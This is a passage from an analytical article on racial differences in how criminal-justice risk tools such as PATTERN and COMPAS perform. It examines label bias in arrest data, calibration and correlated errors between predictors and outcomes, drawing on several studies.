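| Asian | −9.3* | −2.1 | −9.9 | −3.3 |

Black men therefore had fewer new arrests overall than white men with the same general score, but more arrests for violent offences than white men with the same violence score. Calling PATTERN simply biased for or against Black men would miss this difference. The violence result is less certain than the PCRA's because PATTERN counts weapons offences as violent, and arrests for carrying a gun depend partly on whom police search.

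Rates at each risk level show how large the differences are in practice. These are for men on the general tool:

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

Native American men rated low risk had recidivism rates close to those of Black men rated medium risk. The low-risk group included 459 Native American men, though the minimum-risk group included only 34. The ratings underpredicted general recidivism among Native Americans by a large margin, but the underprediction of violence was not significant. This fits the national pattern, in which excess arrests of Native Americans are mostly for less serious offences.

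In the reviewers' figures for the general tool, Black men averaged 42.8 points at their last assessment and white men 29.8, a d of about 0.59. Applying the scoring guide to each group's characteristics indicates that about half of the 13-point difference comes from criminal history points and almost a third from Black men being younger.

Prisoners placed in the two lower risk levels by both the general and violence tools can earn an extra five days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes they complete. The general tool put 59% of Black men and 38% of white men in the upper two levels. Among men with no recidivism, it put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in those levels.

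Chouldechova's result explains only some of that gap in false positives. Half of Black men and 43% of white men had a new arrest or returned to custody. If the tool had had the same precision and miss rate for Black men as for white men, a recidivism rate of 50% would have produced a false positive rate of about 25% for Black men, not 41%. The actual rate is higher because the tool placed so many more Black men above the cut-off. It flagged more of those who were later rearrested or returned to custody, but it was also wrong more often about the men it flagged (34% of Black men, against 28% of white men). Both calibration and false positives therefore count against the general tool's treatment of Black men, whereas in the New York study the two measures pointed in opposite directions.

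The problem predates the current version of PATTERN. NPR reported that mathematical mistakes and other flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category (Connecticut Public, 2022). The Justice Department adopted a rebuilt version in April 2022, but the National Institute of Justice found that the change neither solved nor worsened the differences in prediction. The overprediction for Black women was 6.9 points among those released in 2018 and 7.9 among those released in 2019, while for Hispanic men it fell from about 6 to just over 4. The institute suggests that changing arrest rates may have contributed, although Black women's risk was already overpredicted in the data used to build the tool.

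In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, slides for a criminology conference, PATTERN's own reviewers Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) describe the tool as accurate but say its scores "do not seem fair", meaning that the scores are not calibrated across racial groups. The ACLU argues that nobody can settle whether PATTERN is fair until the department also addresses its inputs and its definition of recidivism. The definition could change the size of the errors. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the general tool overstates their reoffending by more than the 6.6 points measured against rearrest, and the violence tool understates it by less than 4.9.

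## How well does rearrest measure reoffending in different racial groups?

The tests of PATTERN, the PCRA and COMPAS all compare scores with arrest records. If the chance that an offence leads to arrest differs by race, an instrument can pass such a test and still wrongly predict who reoffends.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 400 in each group commit one new offence within two years. A new offence leads to arrest 25% of the time in Group A and 50% in Group B.

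| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Chance that the offence leads to arrest | 25% | 50% |
| Have a new arrest | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffend without an arrest | 300 | 200 |

If two groups offend at the same rate but 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B are rearrested, an instrument that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate Group B as twice as risky on average. This error is called label bias, and it arises when the recorded outcome differs from the true one by different amounts in different groups.

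A calibration test can't detect the problem, because it checks the scores against the same arrest records. If nobody is wrongly arrested and each person commits at most one offence, then:

chance of reoffending = chance of rearrest ÷ chance that an offence leads to arrest

If a tenth of the people whose score is 10% are rearrested in each group, the instrument is calibrated for rearrest at that score. But if police arrest a quarter of reoffenders in Group A and half of those in Group B, then 40% of the people with that score in Group A reoffended (10% ÷ 0.25), compared with 20% in Group B (10% ÷ 0.5).

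Repeat offending reduces the distortion. Someone who commits five offences has a 76% chance of at least one arrest at Group A's rate and a 97% chance at Group B's, assuming the arrests are independent. A yes-or-no record of rearrest is therefore most misleading about people who offend rarely.

### The case for counting only violent arrests

Many researchers try to avoid label bias by testing instruments against arrests for violence, which depend less on police discretion because victims often report violence themselves. Skeem and Lowenkamp called violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available" when they tested the PCRA.

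They also pointed out that surveys of victims and of offenders show racial differences in serious violence similar to those in arrest records. Finally, they argued that when people's PCRA risk factors changed, their likelihood of arrest changed too. This suggests that arrests track conduct, but the same pattern would appear in both groups in the example above, so we can learn little about race from it.

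The comparison with victims' descriptions is the strongest part of the case. Beck and Blumstein (2018) found that the race of arrestees was close to the race of offenders as victims described them. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, made the same comparison with newer data. These are the figures for rape, robbery and aggravated assault:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
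|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders victims described | 36% | 44% | 16% |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 43% | 41% | 12% |
| People arrested | 36% | 39% | 21% |

For Black and white people, no difference between their share of offenders and their share of arrestees was statistically significant. Hispanic people made up a significantly larger share of arrestees than of offenders. That could be label bias against Hispanic people, but it could also arise because victims may recognise an attacker's race without knowing their ethnicity. In 9% of incidents with a single offender, victims couldn't tell whether the offender was Hispanic.

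Victims also report violence less reliably than the argument implies. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, police learned of 73% of robberies and 69% of aggravated assaults in 2024, but only 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. A racial group's shares of offenders and arrestees can also be similar nationally but differ in particular places or for particular crimes, if those differences cancel out.

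### Arrests in 3.5 million violent incidents

Riccardo Fogliato and four colleagues looked for such differences in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police reports from 2007 to 2016 in 16 states that submitted all their crime data to the FBI's incident-based system. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often the incident led to an arrest.

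| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

The rates were similar for murder and rape, and the average gap within states was 2 percentage points. For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders more often, which is the opposite of what most critics of arrest data would expect.

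Much of the gap comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89% of the offenders in Memphis and 57% in the Nashville area. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but the combined figures show a 15-point gap. Memphis strongly affects the state's totals because it had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders.

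Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. The city's arrest rate for simple assault was 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. It accounted for 36% of the state's incidents with Black offenders but 2% of those with white offenders. In South Carolina, police agencies where a larger share of offenders were Black also tended to make fewer arrests per incident, but the state's gap doesn't come from its big cities.

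Arrest rates also varied with the victim's race. When Black offenders committed aggravated assault, police made an arrest in 43% of cases with Black victims and 51% of cases with white victims. For white offenders, the figures were 51% with Black victims and 62% with white victims. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may trust the police less and be less willing to help them. The records offer only limited support for the second explanation, since the share of cases police closed because a victim wouldn't cooperate was about the same for both races. A shortage of officers doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the number of officers per incident was unrelated to the share of offenders who were Black.

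After the researchers accounted for the details of each incident and the police agency, little of the gap in assaults remained. White offenders' odds of arrest were about 3 or 4% higher for assault and 27% higher for robbery. The researchers warn against treating any of these figures as the effect of race, because the estimates changed with the sample. For example, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested for simple assaults and rapes with Black victims.

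*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* cites an earlier study by Lantz and Wenger, who used similar police data and found that incidents with Black offenders led to arrest less often overall. But when Black and white people had committed an offence together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender. Low arrest rates in mainly Black cities therefore don't mean that officers are lenient towards Black suspects.

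The data have important gaps. Police agencies may leave out reports they judge unfounded, and some may not record incidents that end without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. Most Hispanic people are counted as white in the data. Leaving out incidents with several offenders probably affects the results for Black offenders more, since in Beck's figures Black people made up 43% of offenders in those incidents and 22% in incidents with one offender.

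### How arrests can understate Black people's risk

The arrest rates in Memphis and Nashville are close to the 25% and 50% in the two-group example, but here the city with the larger Black share has the lower rate. If 40% of released defendants in each city committed one simple assault that police heard about, about 10% of the Memphis defendants and 22% of the Nashville defendants would have a new arrest for it.

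An instrument built on data from both cities would associate traits common among Memphis defendants with fewer arrests, so it would understate those defendants' risk of reoffending. Most of them are probably Black. If the instrument's predictors didn't distinguish between the cities, it would overpredict rearrest in Memphis and underpredict it in Nashville. A designer who lowered Memphis scores to correct this would make them less accurate at predicting assaults.

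The mix of crimes can have a similar effect. Across all incidents in the 16 states, including those with several offenders, 24% of robberies and 50% of aggravated assaults led to an arrest. Beck found that Black people made up 51% of robbery offenders nationally but 34% of aggravated assault offenders. Because a smaller share of robberies leads to arrest, an instrument that predicts any violent arrest would tend to understate violence among Black people even if police treated everyone who committed the same crime alike.

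PATTERN's violence score understated Black men's risk of violent arrest relative to white men's by 4.9 percentage points. If police miss a larger share of robberies and assaults by Black men than by white men, the score understates Black men's relative risk of violence by more than that, although arrests for carrying a gun could have the opposite effect.

Missed arrests can harm Black people as well as benefit them, because the victim was also Black in 81% of the aggravated assaults by Black offenders in the 16 states.

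### Why self-reports point the other way

Studies that ask people about their own offending tend to find the opposite pattern. In Grunwald's analysis, for instance, Black subjects had committed fewer violent offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests. Zilka and colleagues found in a national survey that Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to be arrested for drug offences and drink-driving. These findings can be consistent with the police data, because the two kinds of study start from different sets of offences:

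chance that an offence leads to arrest = chance that police learn of it × chance of arrest once they know

Police reports can show only whether an offense known to police leads to an arrest, while self-reports also cover offenses that police never learn about. Whether police learn of a drug offense depends heavily on whom they stop and search, while for violence it depends mostly on whether somebody calls them.

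Beck's figures imply roughly 30% more arrests per Black offender than per white offender for all non-fatal violence, including simple assault. Black people made up 28.9% of the offenders described by victims and 33.0% of arrestees, which is 1.14 times their share of offenders. White people made up 52.2% of offenders and 45.9% of arrestees, or 0.88 times their share. Dividing 1.14 by 0.88 gives 1.30. The table repeats this calculation using only offences reported to the police, and then for serious violence alone.

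| Arrests per Black offender, relative to white offenders | Counting all offences | Counting reported offences |
|---|---|---|
| All non-fatal violence | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Serious non-fatal violence | 1.14 | 0.89 |

In both rows, the ratio falls when unreported offences are left out. If Hispanic people are counted as white, as most are in the 16-state data, it falls from 1.19 to 0.91 in the first row and from 0.99 to 0.74 in the second. Across all non-fatal violence, Black offenders then have more arrests per offence than others, but fewer per *reported* offence. Other research cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* finds that people report violence more often when the victim is Black, which would help produce this pattern.

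The ratios are imprecise, since Beck found no statistically significant difference between Black people's shares of offenders and arrestees. Victim surveys also miss people who are in jail or homeless. But an instrument should predict reoffending whether or not anyone reports it, so the ratios that count all offences are more relevant. They suggest that arrests somewhat overstate Black people's share of minor violence, and that for serious violence the error is smaller and could be in either direction. A low arrest rate among *reported* assaults doesn't by itself show that rearrest understates Black people's reoffending.

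There is less evidence about Hispanic people. When Zilka and colleagues added estimated undetected offences to people's records, the gap between Hispanic and white scores stayed below 1% of each instrument's range. But the victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the white rates for violence and property crime. Their method therefore couldn't have detected a difference between Hispanic and white people in how often those offences lead to arrest.

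### How few missing offences can change a fairness finding

Researchers can work out how many undetected offences it would take to change a result, even without knowing how many there are. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They call people who reoffended without a recorded arrest "hidden recidivists". To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that arrest records captured all reoffending by Black defendants, so any hidden recidivists would be white.

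COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. In the Broward County data, a standard statistical test found no sign that the scores were miscalibrated by race (p = 0.49). COMPAS could fail that test if as few as 20 white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested. This is the worst case, in which all 20 had a score of 8, where the rearrest rates for Black and white defendants already differed most. If no more than about 10% of white recidivists at any score could have gone undetected, it would take 30 such defendants for COMPAS to fail.

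A second test compared the two groups across all scores at once. COMPAS could fail this test if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, depending on the hidden recidivists' scores. If 7% were, it might fail whatever their scores. These results show that calibration to rearrest is weak evidence of calibration to reoffending, though they don't show that COMPAS is miscalibrated for reoffending.

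Hidden recidivists also complicate a common defence of COMPAS's unequal error rates, which is that such gaps generally follow from unequal rearrest rates, as Chouldechova proved. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the gaps would shrink if Black and white defendants really reoffended equally often. When they supposed that 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, enough to make the two reoffending rates equal, the gaps grew in most versions of the scenario.

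COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23% and a miss rate of 48% for white defendants. Counting the hidden recidivists as reoffenders would raise the false positive rate towards the higher Black rate only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of them high risk. It would lower the miss rate towards the lower Black rate only if COMPAS had rated more than 52% of them high risk. These can't both be true, so at least one gap has to widen.

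Counting undetected reoffenders could also make an apparent bias disappear. Fogliato and colleagues built an instrument from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overstate white people's risk. In the test data, 13,552 white people had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 with the right distribution of risk scores had reoffended undetected, the instrument would have passed the calibration test. Those 1,001 would make up only 6.9% of all white recidivists, detected and undetected. The PCRA also appeared to overstate white people's risk of rearrest, so undetected reoffending could affect that finding too.

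These calculations assume that the extra undetected offending is all by white people. That is reasonable for drug offences, but the arrest rates in Memphis and Detroit suggest that for some violent crimes the extra undetected offending could be by Black people. An instrument calibrated to rearrest would then understate Black people's risk.

The measured racial gap in reoffending can also depend on which official record researchers use. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) followed defendants whom COMPAS had rated low risk. The share with a new arrest was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, but there was no detectable racial difference in the share who returned to custody. Some of the extra arrests may have been for matters too minor to lead to jail, though a return to custody also depends on court decisions.

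In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. That is too strong for serious violence, where victims described 36% of offenders as Black, while Black people made up 13% of the population. But they are right that an instrument that predicts rearrest less accurately than another could predict reoffending more accurately. Whether this is true of COMPAS depends on how much reoffending went undetected in each racial group, which the Broward County data don't measure.

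## What happens when predictors and outcome share the same error?

The same police forces usually make both the prior arrests and the rearrests, often in the same neighbourhoods. If those forces record one group's offences more fully than another's, the error in the predictor is correlated with the error in the outcome label, which makes the predictor look more useful than it is.

The neighbourhood example from the discussion of mediation shows why. Everyone offended at the same rate, but a first-period arrest still predicted a second one within each race, because police arrested far more people in some neighbourhoods than in others. If people of each race swapped homes with each other at random between the two periods, a first arrest would no longer predict a second one within each race. Their conduct and first-period records would be unchanged, so those records predicted later arrests only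 because people stayed in the same neighbourhoods.

Testing the instrument on thousands of new people from the same area would not reveal the shared error. Their records would predict their rearrests just as well, because the same police produced both. The AUC rises whether a predictor reflects conduct or enforcement.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler describe several ways biased arrest records could bias a risk score, and note that little research has tried to measure the size of that bias. Biased records can give one group extra points, make its members appear to reoffend more often, and distort the weights designers give to predictors. An arrest can also make another arrest more likely, which affects both the record and the outcome.

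### A model of offending, neighbourhood and arrest

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, built a small mathematical model of the problem. It follows people through two periods, numbered 0 and 1. Z is how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood, B is how much the person offends, and A is how often police arrest them. Z varies at random, and the other four variables follow from it:

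B₀ = βZ + noise

B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

The effect of neighbourhood policing on arrests when offending stays the same is α, the effect of offending on arrests is γ, and the link between neighbourhood and offending is β. A fourth number, δ, measures how far people who offend more than their neighbours in one period also do so in the next. Every variable has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. A designer sees the neighbourhood and both sets of arrests, but not the offending.

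The model does not include race, but race still matters because Black and white people often live in different places. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and Black people who delivered drugs had a higher arrest rate than white people who did the same.

The equations that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive give the correlation between past and later arrests:

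correlation of A₀ and A₁ = (α + βγ)² + γ²δ

Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on offending, so β is 0, and set the other three numbers to 0.4, as the paper does. The correlation between past and later arrests is then 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224. The 0.16, or 71% of the total, comes from people living under the same policing in both periods, and the 0.064 comes from people continuing to offend. If policing in the two periods were unrelated, the correlation would be only 0.064, less than a third as large.

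In this example, past arrests still predict later offending to some extent, with a correlation of γδ, or 0.16. A test against rearrest overstates how well they predict offending.

### When a new predictor makes the score worse

Suppose two people each have three prior arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood makes little difference to offending, that person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. They are therefore less likely than the other person to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would add points for living in the heavily policed neighbourhood, when it should subtract them to predict offending.

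In the equations, this shows up as a negative covariance (a measure of whether two things rise and fall together) between neighbourhood and later offending among people with the same record:

Cov(B₁, Z | A₀) = β − (αβ + β²γ + γδ)(α + βγ)

When β is 0, this reduces to −αγδ, which is negative. The matching covariance between neighbourhood and later *arrests* is never negative in the model. With the values above, a designer who predicts later arrests from prior arrests alone gives prior arrests a weight of 0.224. Adding neighbourhood cuts that weight to 0.076 and gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.370, so the score becomes mostly a measure of where people live.

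The designer can't detect the mistake, because very different causes could produce the same arrest data. Suppose extra patrols have no effect on arrests for a given amount of offending (α = 0), and police patrol more where people offend more (β = 0.5). Suppose also that γ is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. The correlations between neighbourhood, past arrests and later arrests are then exactly the same as before. The designer would choose the same weights, but this time adding neighbourhood would be right.

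The table shows the typical size of the prediction error (the root mean squared error) in standard deviations. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.

| What the model predicts | Prior arrests only | Prior arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrests, in both worlds | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Later offending, where only policing differs by neighbourhood | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Later offending, where only offending differs by neighbourhood | 0.96 | 0.87 |

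If neighbourhoods differ only in policing, adding neighbourhood as a predictor makes predictions of arrest more accurate but predictions of offending less accurate than guessing the average. A designer could not tell from rearrests alone, however large the sample, whether neighbourhoods differ only in policing.

A change in policing between the record and the outcome can help, because it breaks the same link that swapping homes broke in the earlier example. Arrest patterns change a lot. The Harvard Gazette reports that Robert Sampson and co-authors applied instruments trained on people born between 1979 and 1988 to people born in the mid-1990s. The instruments overpredicted arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 in every racial group, by up to nearly 90%. This is a reason to be wary of old data, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from policing and how much from young people's conduct.

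### The general condition

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on these particular equations. Let X be the predictors already in a model trained on arrests, and Z a new one. Adding Z changes the average squared error in predicting *offending* by:

(extra variation in arrests that Z explains) − 2 × (average covariance, given X, between the new prediction and offending)

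The first term makes Z look useful in a test against rearrest, but it counts against Z in a test against offending. Adding Z spreads the predictions further apart, which helps only if they move far enough in the right direction. If the covariance in the second term is zero or negative, adding Z must make predictions of offending worse, unless it leaves them unchanged. When Z enters the model as a single weighted term, this happens if, among people with the same X, Z is positively related to arrest and negatively related to offending, or the reverse.

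This condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. For a single weighted term, the formula implies that Z increases the squared error whenever its covariance with offending is less than half its covariance with arrest, given X. In the example with α, γ and δ at 0.4, the covariances have opposite signs only while β is below about 0.09, but adding neighbourhood increases the error until β reaches about 0.38. Between those values, people in heavily policed neighbourhoods offend more than others with the same record, but the model exaggerates the difference.

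By the same rule, prior arrests are worth including in that example, since their covariance with later offending (0.16) is more than half their covariance with later arrests (0.224). Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a predictor can't make predictions of offending worse on average if recorded arrests differ from offending only by random noise unrelated to the predictors.

### Tests on felony and hospital data

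To see how this might work with real defendants, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyzed 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of prior arrests. A second model also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

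The rearrests were real, but nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending that depended on age, prior arrests and a number ρ:

log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + (prior arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if in a high-policing area, otherwise 0)

A 30-year-old with two prior arrests who is outside a high-policing area has a 43% chance of reoffending. Inside one, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. When ρ was negative, the model without location ranked people more accurately by simulated offending. The model with location did better only when ρ was sufficiently positive.

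The simulation tests the mathematics on realistic data, so it isn't evidence that location makes real scores worse. That depends on ρ, which can't be measured from the county's records. A negative value is plausible for drug offences, where heavier patrols produce more arrests for the same conduct. For robbery and assault it could well be positive, since police in Memphis and Detroit make arrests in relatively few reported cases. A district can also have many arrests because it has a lot of crime. The simulation also can't show whether prior arrests themselves get too much weight, because it gives age and prior arrests roughly the weights they have in predicting *rearrest*.

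The paper's other test has a measured outcome, but it comes from medicine. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients often cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending. One used 128 predictors describing current health, and the other used 150 by adding past spending and demographics. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

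The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. The data were synthetic but built to preserve the patterns in real records. This is good evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. But it doesn't show how large the effect is in criminal justice, because past spending measures how much care people received much more directly than a prior arrest measures how closely police watched them.

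### Estimating unrecorded offences in Harris County

Zilka and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on actual instruments. Their simulation, in which the Black-white score gap grew once they matched people on estimated offending instead of arrests, used court records from Harris County for 1992 to 2012. For each type of crime and each group defined by age, sex and race, they calculated:

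unrecorded offences = λ × (arrests ÷ chance that an offence leads to arrest) − arrests

The part in brackets is the estimated total of offences, and λ is the share of them that the simulation assigns to people with an arrest record. Suppose a group has 100 drug arrests, a 5% chance of arrest per offence and a λ of 0.5. The formula implies 2,000 offences, 1,000 of them by people with arrest records. Only 100 of those 1,000 led to an arrest, so 900 are missing from the records. If the chance of arrest were 10%, 400 would be missing.

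The researchers then assigned the missing offences at random within each group, favouring people who already had arrests for the same crime to a degree set by a parameter, ω. They did this in moving ten-year windows, so that an arrest at 18 would not make someone more likely to be assigned an offence at 40. They left the instruments' scores unchanged and varied only which people were matched to the offences.

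| Score | Black-white gap, matched on arrests | Black-white gap, matched on estimated offences | The second gap in the score's own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest (1 to 6) | 1.1% of range | 7.1% | 0.36 points |
| PSA, new violent arrest (1 to 6) | 0.9% | 4.7% | 0.23 points |
| OGRS (a probability) | 0.5% | 4.5% | 4 percentage points |
| VPRAI (0 to 5 in this sample) | 2.8% | 10.7% | 0.54 points |

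The paper's summary gives the top of the range as 11.0%, but the highest figure in its detailed results is 10.7%. Even the larger gaps are modest for an individual. A difference of 0.36 points would arise if about a third of Black people scored one point higher than white people with the same estimated offending, and the rest scored the same. That extra point can still move a person across a cut-off.

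The increase was also concentrated among men. On the PSA's new-arrest score, the gap grew by 8.3 percentage points for men under 30. For women under 30 it grew by 1.7 points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

For their main results, Zilka and colleagues set λ to 1, an extreme choice that assigns every estimated offence to people with a record. They also tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, as well as values estimated from data. The estimated values gave slightly smaller gaps. These values were higher for Black people, probably because more of the white people who offended had never been arrested and so were missing from the sample. But for violence and property crime, the researchers had to estimate λ from rearrest rates, which reintroduced the original problem.

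They also varied ω, the length of the time windows, the grouping of offence counts and the way they smoothed the survey figures. The Black-white gaps changed little, so the result is unlikely to depend on how the missing offences were shared out. These checks are a weaker test of the arrest rates, which came from the same national surveys every time. The reported margins of error, such as 0.25 percentage points either side of 7.1%, cover only the random variation across five runs of the simulation.

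In a separate check, the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. The gap on the PSA's new-arrest score rose to 8.5%, 11.1% and 14.2%. They did not test a smaller racial difference in arrest rates because, they argued, it would not increase the harm. A sceptic would most want that test, given the evidence that some police forces solve fewer assaults in mainly Black cities. If arrest rates in Harris County were equal, the gaps would probably fall towards those in the first column of the table.

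On most instruments, the Hispanic-white gaps changed considerably with λ and ω. The settings used for the main results happened to give the smallest gaps, while the estimated values of λ generally gave the largest. The small gaps in the main results are therefore no reason to think that differential enforcement leaves Hispanic people's scores unaffected.

Zilka and colleagues simulated only past offences, so their results indicate how much differential enforcement may raise the scores of people with similar histories, but not how well those scores predict who will reoffend.

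### When a record leads to the next arrest

A criminal record can itself make a new arrest more likely. Police have the person's fingerprints and photograph, a probation officer may be checking on them, and an officer who looks up their name may be quicker to suspect them. If so, someone with a record is more likely to be arrested than someone without one who commits the same offence, and prior arrests predict rearrest partly because they help to cause it.

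*The Usual Suspects* (Stolzenberg, D'Alessio and Flexon, 2020) looked for this effect in serious crimes reported between 2003 and 2006 in Los Angeles County and four places in Indiana. The data showed whether police arrested the main suspect and whether that suspect had a prior arrest. Suspects with a prior arrest had 29 times the odds of being arrested compared with suspects without one, after controlling for the type of crime, the evidence, the witnesses and the victim.

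The article describes this as "29 times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. Its figures imply that police arrested about 78% of suspects with a record and 30% of those without one. (The text gives 90% and 52%, but the article's table shows that those are the shares of arrested and non-arrested suspects who had a record.) The difference was largest for rape (99% against 29%) and was also large for burglary (55% against 6%). For homicide, police arrested 96% of suspects whether or not they had a record.

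The association is strong, but there are good reasons to doubt that the record caused all of it. The researchers knew whether the suspect had a record in only 28.5% of cases, and their main analysis used 753 cases. Cases where this was unknown were much less likely to have ended in an arrest. Police can't look up someone they haven't identified, and arresting a person gives them a reason to check, so part of the association may come from how the information was collected. Suspects with records may also have been guilty more often, in which case the extra arrests would reflect their conduct.

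Raphael and Rozo's comparison of Californians on either side of their 18th birthday is better evidence of feedback, and it shows a much smaller effect of 11 percentage points. But it covers only whether police book someone after an arrest, so the full effect of a record on the chance of arrest remains unknown.

Even moderate feedback can preserve an old racial difference in arrests after police start ignoring race. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and every member commits one offence in each of two periods. In the first period, police arrest 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B. In the second, they ignore group membership and respond only to arrest records, arresting 30% of people who have one and 10% of those who don't.

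| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a first-period arrest | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, arrested in the second period | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| People without a first-period arrest | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, arrested in the second period | 90 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Everyone arrested in the second period | 120 (12%) | 140 (14%) |

An instrument that scores prior arrests would pass a calibration test here, since people with the same record have the same rearrest rate in both groups. It would also rate people with a record as three times as risky as people without one, and Group B as riskier than Group A, even though all 2,000 people offend at the same rate.

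This affects how to read Stolzenberg and colleagues' findings on race. Before they accounted for criminal records, Black suspects had about 30% lower odds of arrest than white suspects. Afterwards there was no significant difference, and they concluded that earlier studies may have exaggerated the effect of race by leaving out criminal history. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The first comparison used 2,053 cases and the second only 753, so the change may partly come from the different sample. The second estimate was also imprecise. Black suspects' odds of arrest could plausibly have been anywhere from about three quarters to more than twice those of white suspects.

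Even a precise finding of no difference would not explain how the records arose. In the table above, a researcher who compared people with the same record would find that group membership had no effect on second-period arrests, even though unequal policing in the first period produced the whole gap between the groups.

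## Are convictions or missed court dates fairer measures than arrests?

Designers who distrust arrest records can count convictions instead. The PSA and the VPRAI do this for criminal history, and OGRS uses convictions and cautions for both criminal history and the outcome it predicts. A conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt, while police can arrest someone on suspicion. Counting convictions should leave out people whom police arrested by mistake and cases that prosecutors couldn't support.

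How much using a different measure helps depends on why one group has more arrests. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit one offence. Police arrest 100 of the offenders in Group A and 180 in Group B, along with 20 people in Group B who have done nothing.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |
| Arrests | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
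| Convictions, if courts dismiss only the unfounded arrests | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Convictions, if courts dismiss 30% of A's cases and 40% of B's | 70 | 120 | 1.7 |
| Jail terms, if 40% of A's convictions and 60% of B's bring one | 28 | 72 | 2.6 |

Even if a court made no mistakes and threw out exactly the 20 unfounded cases, Group B would still have 1.8 times as many convictions for the same number of offences. The remaining disparity arises because police catch more of Group B's offenders. A trial doesn't correct for this, because those defendants are guilty and the court doesn't consider whether police would have caught someone else who did the same thing.

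Dismissals can shrink the disparity further for reasons unrelated to innocence, such as a witness who doesn't turn up. The effect follows from:

conviction ratio = arrest ratio × (share of B's arrests that end in conviction ÷ share of A's)

If Group B's arrest rate is twice Group A's, courts dismiss 30% of Group A's cases and 40% of Group B's, and the rest end in conviction, then Group B's conviction rate is 2.0 × (0.60 ÷ 0.70), or about 1.7, times Group A's. Courts would have to dismiss 65% of Group B's cases to make the conviction rates equal. If more of Group B's defendants accept harsher plea deals that include jail, the gap in jail sentences can exceed the gap in arrests. The PSA and the IRAS-PAT both count past sentences to jail or prison, so their scores would reflect the wider gap.

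### Pleas, dismissals and diversion

More than 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, according to research that Criminal Legal News cites. The campaign group Fair Trials (2022) argues that this hides biased policing, because defendants who plead guilty give up the chance to challenge an officer's conduct or look into the officer's history. It also relays reports from defence lawyers that Black clients may plead guilty more often, or on worse terms, because they don't trust judges and juries to treat them fairly. Those reports are anecdotal. A guilty plea is an admission, so most of these convictions probably reflect an offence, but a plea is weak evidence that the arrest would have survived a challenge.

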